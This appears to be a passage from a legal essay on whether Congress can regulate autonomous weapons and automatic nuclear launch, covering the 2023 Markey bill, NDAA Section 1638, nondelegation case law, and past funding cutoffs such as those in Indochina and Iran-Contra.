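Deeks thinks the law on such a delegation is complicated and doesn't conclude that it is always illegal. She urges Congress to require strong oversight. Her worries come from earlier work on secret presidential delegations, including Eisenhower's and more recent ones that let the military launch offensive cyber operations without the President's approval. Such delegations can weaken civilian command, produce actions the President did not intend and hide who made the decision.

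The premise about speed holds for interception but is doubtful for retaliation. A hypersonic missile fired from 1,000 kilometres away takes about ten minutes to arrive, which may be too short for a considered decision. But a counterattack can come after the missile lands, as long as it happens before the enemy destroys the weapons or the people who would order it. Eisenhower feared losing the President and the communications, and a human successor or commander can solve that problem. The United States also keeps nuclear missiles on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so it could retaliate hours later.

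The President's power to repel sudden attacks goes back to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed giving Congress the power to "declare" war instead of to "make" it. Whether the President's power extends to an automatic response depends on what has happened:

- An enemy fires a missile and the system shoots it down. The enemy began the fighting, and the President's power plainly covers the response.
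- An enemy fires a missile and the system bombs its launch sites. The President could probably order this, but the choice of targets and scale may decide whether the clash becomes a war.
- Nobody has fired anything and the system reacts to a false alarm. There is no attack to repel, so the machine's side has started the war.

Deeks's conclusion is right about false alarms and at least arguable for counterattacks, but it doesn't fit interception unless the software mistakes an airliner for a missile. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Lawyers might excuse a President who reasonably but mistakenly believed that an attack was under way. Software has no belief in that sense, so a court or Congress would have to assess whether the President had been reasonable to trust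 it, perhaps years earlier.

The same problem can arise on the ground. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, quotes a scenario from the New York Times in which an Estonian soldier trips on the Russian border, his rifle goes off and an armed Russian robot records the shots. If the robot fired back, it could start a war over an accident. An officer might have made the same mistake, but could also have seen that the soldier had tripped.

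Congress could base a law on this difference. It could permit automatic interception, so that ships could still defend themselves, and require a person to approve any strike on another country's territory.

### The 2023 bill on nuclear launch

Legislators have concentrated on nuclear launch, the most dangerous automatic response. On May 1, 2023, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* with Senators Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. The bill would have barred federal spending on the use of an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch.

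The bill defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. That is more exact than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill took its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09 as it stood on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have loosened the ban by rewriting the directive. Even so, commanders could still have received launch authority in advance, since they are human. Software that only warned the President of an attack or recommended a response might also have fallen outside the ban, because it would not engage a target on its own.

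The Senate and House versions of the bill both died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists no action on either version after its introduction, although the House version had 25 cosponsors, five of them Republicans.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who backed the House bill, also tried to add a human-control requirement to the annual defense bill. His June 2023 draft, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), required the defense secretary to ensure meaningful human control over any nuclear launch and defined that phrase. A July revision kept the requirement but dropped the definition, which would have left the Pentagon to decide what counted as control.

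### Congress's power against the President's command

If the bill had passed, a President might have argued that it was unconstitutional. *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* (Deeks and Waxman, 2023) sets out the arguments each side would probably make. Waxman is a law professor at Columbia and a former Pentagon and State Department official.

The executive usually objects that Congress may not direct tactics, and that choosing how to use a weapon already in the arsenal is tactical. Supporters of the bill could reply that it sets a general policy against a kind of machine and leaves battlefield decisions alone. They could add that if Congress can refuse to build a weapon, it can surely build one with restrictions. The executive would answer that Congress cannot use its control of money to impose an unconstitutional condition.

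Deeks and Waxman found only one case in which Congress restricted the President's use of an existing weapon, the anti-personnel mine, and Congress repealed that restriction before it had any practical effect. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act is a stronger precedent for congressional control because it gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission. But it also let the President order their transfer to the military, so it restrained the generals more than the President. Deeks and Waxman think claims of exclusive presidential power over tactics are "often overstated", though the limits of Congress's power remain unclear.

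A less familiar objection concerns the chain of command. In 1860 Attorney General Jeremiah Black advised President Buchanan that the commander in chief decides "what officer shall perform any particular duty". In 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel used similar reasoning against a bill that would have stopped the President from placing American troops under United Nations command. It advised that Congress could make general rules for the military but could not take away the President's choice of "particular persons" for command functions. Deeks and Waxman expect the executive to apply this reasoning to machines.

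The case for extending the precedents to machines is weaker than the precedents themselves. Both opinions concern people, and the President's choice among officers has always depended on ranks that Congress creates and appointments that the Senate confirms. NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum on military AI, also defines a chain of command as a succession of individuals. Supporters of a ban could argue that a ban protects the President's command by preventing a machine from exercising it.

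In a 1981 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel accepted that Congress can forbid a President to delegate a duty that a statute imposes, but advised that Presidents may make arrangements with subordinates so that the chain of command works "swiftly and effectively in time of crisis". Deeks and Waxman infer that Congress could bar a machine from launching when the President relies on a statute, but that the President would have a stronger case for allowing it when relying on Article II to defend the country against attack.

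The Markey bill is therefore on its weakest legal ground in the one situation in which anyone would want an automatic launch. Deeks and Waxman suggest that Congress could instead refuse to fund the development of such a system. Congress's power to decide what the military owns is much firmer, and no President could switch on a system that didn't exist. A ban on use alone would leave the President with a finished system and an argument for ignoring the law in an emergency.

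### How far Congress may regulate operations

The argument over nuclear launch is part of a wider dispute about whether Congress may set rules for fighting. In an August 2002 memo, lawyers in President George W. Bush's Justice Department claimed that Congress could not set the terms on which the President controls "the conduct of operations during a war". The memo was about interrogation, but the same principle would also rule out most laws on how to use autonomous weapons. According to Mansour's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations* (Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy, 2026), the department later withdrew the memo, but its arguments remain in use.

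Scholars disagree about how far Congress can control the President's conduct of war. William Howard Taft, a former President, wrote in 1916 that Congress could not order the army to fight battles on a particular plan. Jules Lobel accepts that Congress cannot take over command, but thinks it can override the President on everything else. Saikrishna Prakash doubts that the title of commander in chief carries any exclusive military powers. David Barron and Martin Lederman traced the question through American history in two 2008 articles and argued that the commander-in-chief clause does not generally let a President disregard statutes on the conduct of war.

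Mansour argues from the original meaning of the Constitution that Congress may enact standing rules of engagement. Dan Maurer reaches a similar conclusion by a different test. He argues that Congress may write rules that carry out legal obligations, such as those in the law of war, but that operational choices requiring military judgment presumptively belong to the President.

Mansour's approach and Maurer's test could lead to different conclusions if Congress enacted the rule against launching the radar-hunting drones within ten kilometres of a city. Under Mansour's approach, it looks like a standing rule of engagement, which Congress can enact in advance. Maurer's test is less favourable because the law of war requires commanders to take precautions for civilians but sets no ten-kilometre buffer. The President could therefore argue that the distance is a matter of military judgment. A statute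 requiring a check for civilian radars before launch would have a better chance under both.

Mansour doesn't expect such a statute to settle matters in practice, because Presidents claim an independent duty to interpret the Constitution and courts have been reluctant to intervene in national security. Deeks and Waxman made a similar prediction about the nuclear ban. A President could sign it with a statement promising to apply it only as far as the commander-in-chief power allowed, and announce that nobody planned to build such a system. The constitutional question would then remain open until a President wanted to build one.

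### What the 2025 defense act requires

Congress did pass a much weaker provision on AI and nuclear weapons in December 2024. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025, which the AGORA database reproduces as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, consists of a statement of opinion, called a "sense of Congress", and a statement of policy. Under the policy, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" to carry out the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

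Supporters have described the provision as stronger than that. Encode, which helped draft it, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures final authorization stays under human control. In September 2026, Lieu and Markey asked President Trump to seek a commitment from Xi Jinping that humans would control nuclear launches, and wrote that the United States "already requires" a human in the loop, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US* (2026).

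The text uses "should" where a binding rule would use "shall", and it has no funding bar, penalty, reporting duty or named official responsible for compliance, so the word "requires" is too strong. American courts generally treat such statements as unenforceable guidance. The text also protects human action only in executing decisions "by the President", so it might not cover a launch ordered by a commander or a decision that the President had left to software. An earlier House version declared a policy of keeping a "human in the loop" for critical nuclear decisions, according to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group.

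Section 1638 still has some legal value. Under Justice Jackson's framework in *Youngstown*, a President who built an automatic launch system could no longer claim that Congress had been silent. A court might read the policy as implied disapproval, though that would be a weak basis for striking down a military decision.

### Why a nuclear rule is easier to agree on

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted a flat ban on using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Legislators find such a ban easier to support than general limits on autonomous weapons.

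A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons would not remove any capability the armed forces are known to have. The Pentagon already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use. A general ban on weapons that select their own targets would cover the Phalanx, and admirals who remember the 1987 missile attack on the USS *Stark* would oppose it. If defensive weapons were exempt, the dispute would shift to which weapons count as defensive.

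A nuclear launch is also a single, unmistakable event, so a statute can name it, whereas a general rule has to settle when a person has "selected" a target. Governments also share an interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear war. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security website, reports that nuclear powers agree, at least for now, on how devastating an accidental launch would be.

The ban also takes little political effort for a President to accept, because it reserves to the President a decision that Presidents already want to keep. By contrast, a rule requiring human approval for each drone strike would slow thousands of officers in the middle of a war. The nuclear consensus may not last. The same essay notes that automatic retaliation could look stabilizing, since an enemy certain of a response has less reason to attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the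 1980s to make retaliation possible after its leaders had died, but by most accounts the system left the launch itself to a small crew in a bunker.

Agreement is harder when the rule extends beyond the launch itself. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out. Under the committee's text, a President could have ten minutes to decide on a launch, with software supplying the warning, the name of the attacker and the list of targets. The President would still make the decision, but would have little chance of noticing an error in that information.

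## The Supreme Court's delegation cases and whether they reach machines

The dispute over nuclear launch concerns how far Congress may restrict a President, while the nondelegation doctrine concerns how much of its own power Congress may give away. Article I gives Congress all the legislative powers that the Constitution grants, and the Supreme Court has inferred that Congress cannot transfer them. Read strictly, that rule would threaten any statute that lets the President choose the enemy, and it might offer a way to challenge weapons that choose their own targets. But the Court has struck down a grant of power to the executive on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, and it has been even more lenient about war.

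### The test and the two laws that failed it

Congress can't foresee every detail, so the Court had to separate ordinary discretion from a transfer of lawmaking. Its test comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), which concerned a law that let the President adjust import duties to equalize production costs at home and abroad. Chief Justice Taft wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress may delegate such a task if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the recipient to follow. The Court held that the goal of equalizing costs met this test.

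| Case | What Congress handed over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *J. W. Hampton* (1928) | Adjusting tariffs to equalize production costs | Upheld, 9–0 |
| *Panama Refining* (1935) | Banning interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas | Struck down, 8–1 |
| *Schechter Poultry* (1935) | Approving codes of "fair competition" for whole industries | Struck down, 9–0 |
| *Gundy* (2019) | Deciding how a sex-offender registry applied to people convicted before it existed | Upheld, 5–3 |
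| *Consumers' Research* (2025) | Setting the charge that telephone companies pay to subsidize service | Upheld, 6–3 |

The two provisions the Court struck down were both in a New Deal statute, the National Industrial Recovery Act. One let the President ban certain oil shipments but set no policy for when he should. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition", mostly drafted by trade groups, that set wages, hours and business practices. The justices thought that phrase was far too vague to guide a power over most of the economy.

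*Gundy v. United States* seemed to signal a revival of the nondelegation doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for four justices upheld the registry law by reading it narrowly. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but offered to reconsider the test in a later case. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented and proposed a stricter test. Congress would have to make the policy decisions itself, but it could let others fill in details, find the facts that trigger a rule, or do work that already falls partly within their own constitutional powers.

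The revival stalled in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress requires telephone carriers to pay "sufficient" money into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate each quarter. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the power, and must provide standards that let courts and the public check whether an agency has obeyed. Congress has to give more guidance when the power is broader. She held that "sufficient" set a maximum as well as a minimum.

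Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito would have required Congress to set a tax rate, or at least a cap. They noted that the charge had risen from under 4 percent of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37 percent, with no change in the statute. But Roberts, who had joined the *Gundy* dissent, sided with Kagan, as did Justices Amy Coney Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh. AEI's *Surprise! USF Decision Signals Admin Law Revolution* (2025) concluded that Kavanaugh's separate opinion would probably defeat future efforts to tighten the test.

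### The exception for foreign affairs and war

In 1936, a year after the two invalidations, the Court was much more willing to accept a delegation in foreign affairs. Bolivia and Paraguay were at war, and Congress had let the President ban arms sales to them if he found that a ban might help restore peace. Prosecutors charged the Curtiss-Wright company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The Court upheld the law seven to one in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* Justice George Sutherland wrote that Congress must often give the President "a degree of discretion and freedom from statutory restriction" abroad that it could not give at home.

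Scholars have attacked *Curtiss-Wright* for decades. Sutherland claimed that power over foreign affairs had passed from the British Crown to the nation without going through the Constitution, but later historians found little support for this. *Delegating War Powers* adds that the arms law was narrow, despite the Court's sweeping language, and had nothing to do with starting a war. Gorsuch made the same point in 2026. The law covered one class of goods and two countries, and the President could act only after consulting other governments in the Americas and making a finding. It would probably have passed the test for domestic laws.

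*Loving v. United States* (1996) is a firmer precedent for military matters. A court-martial had sentenced a soldier, Dwight Loving, to death for murdering two taxi drivers. Congress had left the President to define the aggravating circumstances that make a murderer eligible for execution. The Court upheld the arrangement without dissent, reasoning that Congress can give less guidance when it delegates to someone who already has constitutional authority over the subject, as the President does over military discipline as commander in chief. Congress can therefore let the President set conditions under which the military may kill, although in this case a panel of officers decided whether Loving met them.

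The latest evidence of the justices' views is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets a President "regulate" imports in an emergency. Six justices held that the law does not authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to grant extraordinary powers clearly. Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough to decide the case.

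Several justices also wrote about war and national security:

- Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito in dissent, would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs at all. He thinks Congress usually means to give the President wide latitude there, and spells out limits when it wants them. In his 2025 concurrence he had written that the nondelegation doctrine plays "an even more limited role" in national security.
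- Gorsuch rejected a general exception for foreign affairs. But he accepted that both doctrines may have less force where the President and Congress share authority, and gave the armed forces as an example, since Congress raises and regulates them and the President commands them.
- Thomas would confine the nondelegation doctrine to rules that set the conditions for depriving people of life, liberty or property. Congress could delegate its other powers freely, including the power to raise armies.
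- Roberts, writing for himself, Gorsuch and Barrett, held that foreign affairs made no difference to tariffs, because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. He left other powers for another day.

Thomas's theory concerns laws that bind people within the country. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, explains that it bars Congress from delegating only "core" powers, those that threaten private rights. The power to kill a foreign radar crew in wartime would fall outside that category, though the power to kill an American citizen at home with a drone might not. Gorsuch objected that under this theory Congress could hand over even the power to declare war, perhaps permanently. He had raised the same possibility at oral argument, and Root (2026), in the magazine *Reason*, called the idea dangerous.

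Lawfare, a website on national security law, suggested that the tariff ruling might contain a structural principle that reaches far beyond trade. Even if it does, Gorsuch's version would do little to limit a war Congress has authorized. At least four justices would give Congress extra room to delegate military power. Gorsuch would do so because the President shares that power, and the three dissenters would because they see foreign affairs as entirely different.

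### The 2001 authorization under both tests

Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed an authorization for use of military force that gave the President broad power in one sentence. He may use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons "he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks. Congress named no enemy, set no end date or geographical limit, and did not mention weapons. Presidents have since used the statute against groups that did not exist in 2001, arguing that they were successors or associates of al-Qaeda.

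The statute would very probably pass the intelligible-principle test. Congress stated a policy of preventing further terrorism by those responsible for the attacks, and it limited the President's authority to targets linked to those attacks. Courts have accepted much vaguer instructions, such as licensing radio stations in the "public interest". The statute is weakest on Kagan's requirement that courts and the public be able to check compliance, because the President decides who falls within it, and administrations have at times kept the list of groups secret.

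Gorsuch's stricter test is harder to apply. Congress may leave questions of fact to the President, such as whether an organization aided the attacks, but whether force is "appropriate" is a policy judgment that includes the decision to go to war with a particular country. Gorsuch would probably uphold the statute anyway, since he wrote in 2026 that an authorization of force brings in the President's own powers as commander in chief. That reasoning works well once a war is under way, but less well for the decision to begin one, unless the President already shares the power to begin wars.

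The 2002 Iraq statute has the opposite weakness, because it named a single country but left the whole decision to fight to the President. If the justices ever extended Gorsuch's demand about taxes to war, Congress would have to set a limit as definite as a tax cap, such as a named enemy, an area or an expiry date, and neither statute had all three.

The Court has read the 2001 statute broadly. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), an American captured in Afghanistan argued that Congress had authorized force but not the detention of citizens. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in the main opinion that holding captured fighters is "a fundamental incident of waging war", so Congress did not need to mention it. The government could make the same argument about autonomous weapons, because choosing weapons is as old a part of war as taking prisoners.

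O'Connor based her conclusion on long-standing practice in war, but warned that it might unravel if a conflict proved entirely unlike the ones that had shaped that practice. A challenger could argue that until recently a person nearly always chose what to attack. The government would cite mines and homing torpedoes as counterexamples, and would probably win.

### What the history of delegated war shows

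The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether Congress may delegate the decision to start a war. *Delegating War Powers* argues that this question matters more in practice than the familiar one about the President's independent power, because every major American war from Vietnam to Iraq rested on such a delegation. The war on Iran, which no statute authorized, has since broken that pattern. Some critics think war is too grave for Congress to delegate, while others think Congress has unusual freedom to delegate it because the President already has military powers. The article finds that history supports neither position.

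Early delegations of the power to begin a war were rare and narrow, and legislators sometimes expressed strong concern about them. Between the Civil War and the Second World War, Congress made no significant delegations of this power, even as the country became a world power. Broad authorizations became normal only in the Cold War, when Congress used them for problems the framers had not imagined, such as nuclear deterrence. Even then, constitutional objections to delegation returned whenever a war became controversial, notably during Vietnam. The article gives this history as a reason to doubt that "foreign affairs" is a single category with one lenient rule.

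Defenders of modern authorizations can reply that government practice is evidence of what the Constitution permits. Lawyers call this historical gloss, and the idea comes partly from Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in the steel seizure case. Congress has passed broad authorizations for several decades, and presidents of both parties have relied on them. Thomas's dissent in the tariff case traces the practice to the founding era. In 1791 Congress let President Washington raise 2,000 troops at his discretion, and in 1794 it let him impose embargoes whenever he thought public safety required them.

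These precedents do not quite match the conclusion. They concern raising troops, which *Delegating War Powers* distinguishes from deciding to use them. Frankfurter also had in mind a practice that nobody had questioned, but people have questioned this one repeatedly. In 1798 four members of the House objected, on nondelegation grounds, to letting President Adams raise an army of up to 10,000 men. Congress passed the bill anyway, so Gorsuch can cite the debate as evidence that legislators took the principle seriously, while Thomas can cite the vote as evidence that it did not stop them.

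Historical gloss, the argument from long practice, supports the recent authorizations better than it supports a claim about the Constitution's original meaning. Courts are very unlikely to reject a practice under which the country has fought several wars. But that history concerns who may start a war. A President who has lawfully started one chooses its weapons under a different power, and the case for presidential discretion is stronger there.

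### When the recipient is a machine

The nondelegation doctrine governs what Congress gives the President, but the commander who launches the 200 radar-hunting drones has no legislative power to delegate. Two related bodies of law fit this case more closely. One concerns subdelegation, in which someone who has received authority passes it on. The other limits the transfer of public power to private parties.

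Officials can usually pass authority down within their own organization. Under section 301 of Title 3, the President may assign statutory functions to the head of a department or another Senate-confirmed official, but must do so in writing and remains responsible for the result. Section 113 of Title 10 gives the defense secretary a similar power within the department, and Secretary Hegseth may rely on it for the Autonomous Warfare Command.

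Courts presume, however, that an agency may not let outsiders make its decisions unless Congress has allowed it. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the FCC could not let state regulators decide which parts of their networks telephone companies must share with competitors. An agency may ask outsiders for facts or advice, but when they make the decision, it can be unclear whom to hold responsible.

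A drone is neither an official nor a person in the department, so even if it can receive authority, neither statute provides for delegating to it. Congress has passed no law that lets commanders delegate to software.

The rule on private parties comes from *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had allowed some coal producers to set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private companies power over competitors whose interests might be opposed to theirs. Four years later, the Court approved a revised scheme in which coal companies only proposed prices and a government agency made the final decision.

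The Supreme Court applied that distinction in 2025 to the FCC's use of a private company to estimate the costs of its telephone fund. Kagan's opinion upheld the arrangement mainly because the company could not make policy, had to ask the FCC when the rules were unclear, and produced figures that had no effect until the FCC approved them. Jackson joined the opinion but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

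### Whether a weapon can be a delegate

The obvious objection to applying the delegation cases to machines is that a weapon is property. A soldier who fires a rifle delegates nothing to it, and an officer who lays a minefield does not appoint the mines to an office. Because a drone cannot refuse an order, explain a decision or be punished for it, as an office-holder can, the law treats its strikes as acts of the person who launched it. This keeps responsibility with a human being, as critics of autonomous weapons want, whereas calling the drone a delegate might help a commander shift blame to it.

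A drone may attack a target that no person chose, even indirectly. An officer who lays a mine doesn't pick the victim but does adopt a rule, that the mine explodes under a certain weight, and could have stated it beforehand. Drones that compare radar signals with a stored list are similar, since anyone can read the list. But if engineers train an image-recognition system on thousands of pictures of radars, it might attack a weather station because of a pattern that none of them noticed. No person would have chosen the weather station or the criterion that led to the attack, and the commander would have chosen only to accept the risk of such errors.

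That comes close to what the nondelegation doctrine forbids, a grant of power with no principle to guide its use. The Court's requirements of a general policy and boundaries translate fairly well to a commander's orders. The description of a radar serves as the policy, and the area and hours set the boundaries. Under the rule that broader powers need more guidance, a commander would have to give much more guidance for an area the size of Luxembourg over three weeks than for one square kilometre over ten minutes. No court applies this test to a commander's orders, but Congress or the Pentagon could adopt it as a standard for using autonomous weapons.

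The FCC's arrangement suggests a stricter standard. Like the private company, the drones cannot write their own instructions. But the company had to refer unclear cases to the FCC, whereas a drone that attacks on an ambiguous signal has settled the question itself. Nobody approves the individual strikes either, unless the launch order counts as approval of all of them. Engineers could program drones to leave doubtful signals alone or refer them to an operator.

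Maven, the targeting software used in the Iran war, would easily pass the private-delegation test, because an officer approves every target it helps to identify. The challengers in 2025 complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the company's figures, and Kagan answered that approval is enough "regardless of how freely given". Either six minutes or six seconds of review per target would satisfy that rule. The private-delegation cases would therefore restrict drones that attack alone but allow the hurried human approval that seems to have failed at Minab.

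The Court's concern in *Carter Coal* about self-interested private parties applies more to the manufacturer than to the weapon. A drone has no interests of its own, but the company that sells it has commercial ones, and its engineers help decide what the software will recognize as a radar. If the company could change that definition through an update that no official approved, a private firm would in effect be choosing targets. Directive 3000.09 reduces this risk by requiring new tests after such changes, but the Pentagon can revise the directive.

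A challenger might also argue that the two delegations are unlawful in combination. Congress gives the President vague authority to fight, a commander gives software vague authority to strike, and nobody has clearly decided that a particular person should die. The appeals court in the telephone case had accepted a similar argument, that two lawful delegations could add up to an unlawful one. The Supreme Court rejected it because one doctrine stops agencies from legislating and the other stops private bodies from governing, so nearly breaking both does not amount to breaking either. A lawyer could answer that both military delegations weaken the same thing, human control over killing, but judges would then have to extend a theory that the Court had just declined to adopt.

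### Getting to court, and what a clear-statement rule would add

A court is very unlikely to decide these questions. Standing and the political question doctrine already keep most war-powers cases out of court. Delegation claims face a further obstacle, because the leading cases involved people whose money or liberty the government had taken. Hampton was an importer who had paid a duty, Gundy was a convicted defendant, and Hamdi was in military custody. After a drone strike abroad, nobody is in custody or has a payment to contest. The person with the strongest claim is dead, and the family is unlikely to get a hearing.

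A prosecution is the most likely exception. If the military charged an officer over a drone's attack, the officer's lawyers might argue about who had authority to do what. But they would have little reason to call the launch an unlawful delegation, since that would amount to another accusation against the officer.

A clear-statement rule is more modest than striking down a law. A court applying one would leave a general authorization of force in place, but would not read it as permission for weapons that select their own human targets unless Congress had said so expressly. The President would then have to win a vote in Congress to get that permission. At present Congress has to act to impose a limit, and would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

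The major questions doctrine is the nearest thing to such a rule, and Gorsuch's opinion in the tariff case lists clues for applying it. For autonomous weapons under the 2001 statute, those clues point both ways. The power would be new and the statute is old, which counts against the President. But weapons are within the military's expertise, and force is the statute's central subject, so the government would not be finding a large power in a minor clause.

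The greater problem is that there appears to be no majority on the Court for imposing a clear-statement rule on weapons. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, Gorsuch would weaken it where the President has military powers of his own, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson saw no need for it even in the tariff case.

Congress could itself provide that no authorization of force covers autonomous attacks on people unless it specifically mentions such attacks. Section 8 of the War Powers Resolution already contains a similar rule, which forbids inferring permission for hostilities from a statute that does not specifically grant it. A President who relied on a general authorization for autonomous attacks would then be acting against a prohibition from Congress, the situation in which Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest. Today the government can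 claim to be in his strongest category.

The precedent also shows how such a rule can fail. Section 8 specifically rules out inferring permission from a vote to fund a war. In 2000 the Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless advised that Congress had authorized continued bombing of Serbia by funding it, reasoning that one Congress cannot dictate how a later one expresses its will. A clear-statement rule also matters only when a President relies on a statute. Trump cited no authorization from Congress for the war on Iran, so the rule would have changed nothing. To cover such a war, Congress would have to pass a prohibition that applies whatever authority the President claims.

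## Limits that Congress tied to money

A prohibition that Congress attaches to money applies whatever authority the President claims. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if a law appropriates it, so even a President who claims an independent power to fight needs Congress to fund the fighting. Funding limitations have proved "much more efficacious" than the War Powers Resolution and its sixty-day clock, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* (2007). But presidents have not always complied. President Nixon obeyed the limits on fighting in Indochina, the Reagan administration secretly evaded one on Nicaragua, and the Obama administration openly broke one on prisoners without penalty.

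### Ground troops and bombers in Indochina

In December 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from using that year's money to send ground combat troops into Laos or Thailand. In the clause, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler's Precedents* reproduces, Congress described the ban as in line with "the expressed intention of the President", so it did not restrict Nixon's stated plans.

Four months later Nixon sent ground troops into Cambodia. Senators John Sherman Cooper and Frank Church proposed cutting off money for American combat there, and the Senate agreed, but the House did not. The version that became law in January 1971 barred spending only on ground combat troops in Cambodia and on advisers to its army. The troops had left six months earlier, and the law didn't mention aircraft. Ground forces stayed out, but the bombing continued for another two and a half years. In 1973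 a congressman asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, what Americans were doing in Cambodia. According to GAO, the State and Defense departments maintained that a military team handling equipment there did not breach the ban on advisers.

In June 1973, Congress added a ban on the bombing of Cambodia to a spending bill. Nixon vetoed the bill, writing in *Veto of the Supplemental Appropriations Bill* (1973) that the ban would "cripple or destroy" the chances of a settlement in Cambodia. But the fiscal year ended on June 30 and the government needed new money within days, so Nixon accepted a compromise that let the bombing continue until August 15. After that date, no money from any existing appropriation could finance combat "in or over or from off the shores of" Vietnam, Laos or Cambodia. The cutoff did not require anyone to sign or certify anything, and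 any further American bombing of Cambodia would have been a visible breach.

Nixon wrote to Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield that the administration would obey, according to a list of White House files in the CIA's *Memoranda for the President August 1973* (1973). The bombing stopped on August 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations*.

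Three operations in 1975 tested the ban. President Ford sent 350 Marines to evacuate Phnom Penh, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 19750412A*, and 865 to evacuate Saigon. In May, Marines attacked Cambodian forces to recover the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship, and its crew. Antonin Scalia, later a Supreme Court justice, was then the Justice Department's adviser on executive power and had about an hour to assess the evacuations. In the Justice Department's *Use of Troops in Vietnam and Cambodia* (1975), he reported advising that troops who only safeguarded an evacuation were not in "hostilities", but conceded there was "room for argument". The following year GAO also distinguished rescues from "combat activity". The operations these interpretations allowed were brief and public, and Ford did not resume the bombing.

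### How the Reagan administration got round the Boland amendments

From 1981 the CIA armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Representative Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the limits on that aid. In December 1982 the House voted 411 to 0 to bar the CIA and the Pentagon from supporting armed groups "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua". The contras had that purpose, but the Reagan administration argued that only its own purpose counted. It continued the aid, saying that it was intercepting weapons bound for El Salvador.

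Congress replaced the test of purpose with a spending cap, which limited support for the contras in fiscal year 1984 to $24 million from the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities". The CIA reportedly got round the cap by charging its general operating budget for a $1.2 million ship that it used while mining Nicaraguan harbours. After the mining became public, Congress cut the amount to zero in October 1984. The ban covered direct and indirect support, and only a new vote in Congress could lift it.

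President Reagan told his staff to keep the contras together "body and soul". Led by Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, the staff of the National Security Council, a White House body that normally advises and coordinates, took over the work the CIA could no longer do. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) found that the President and his aides raised $34 million for the contras from other countries. A private organization called the Enterprise ran the supply operation with its own aircraft, ship and Swiss bank accounts. More than $47 million passed through those accounts, according to Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who prosecuted the case. North also gave the contras some of the profits from secret missile sales to Iran, which the administration hoped would free American hostages in Lebanon.

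After the investigations began, officials argued that the council was not an agency "involved in intelligence activities". The only legal opinion from the time that supported this argument came from a government lawyer who had never practised law before taking the job. He told Congress that nobody had informed him the staff was running operations. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, kept the opinion secret because he feared that Congress would close the loophole if it learned of the argument, according to the committees' report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). The lawyer also warned in the opinion that the ban might cover North personally if the Pentagon paid his salary, and the Pentagon did pay it.

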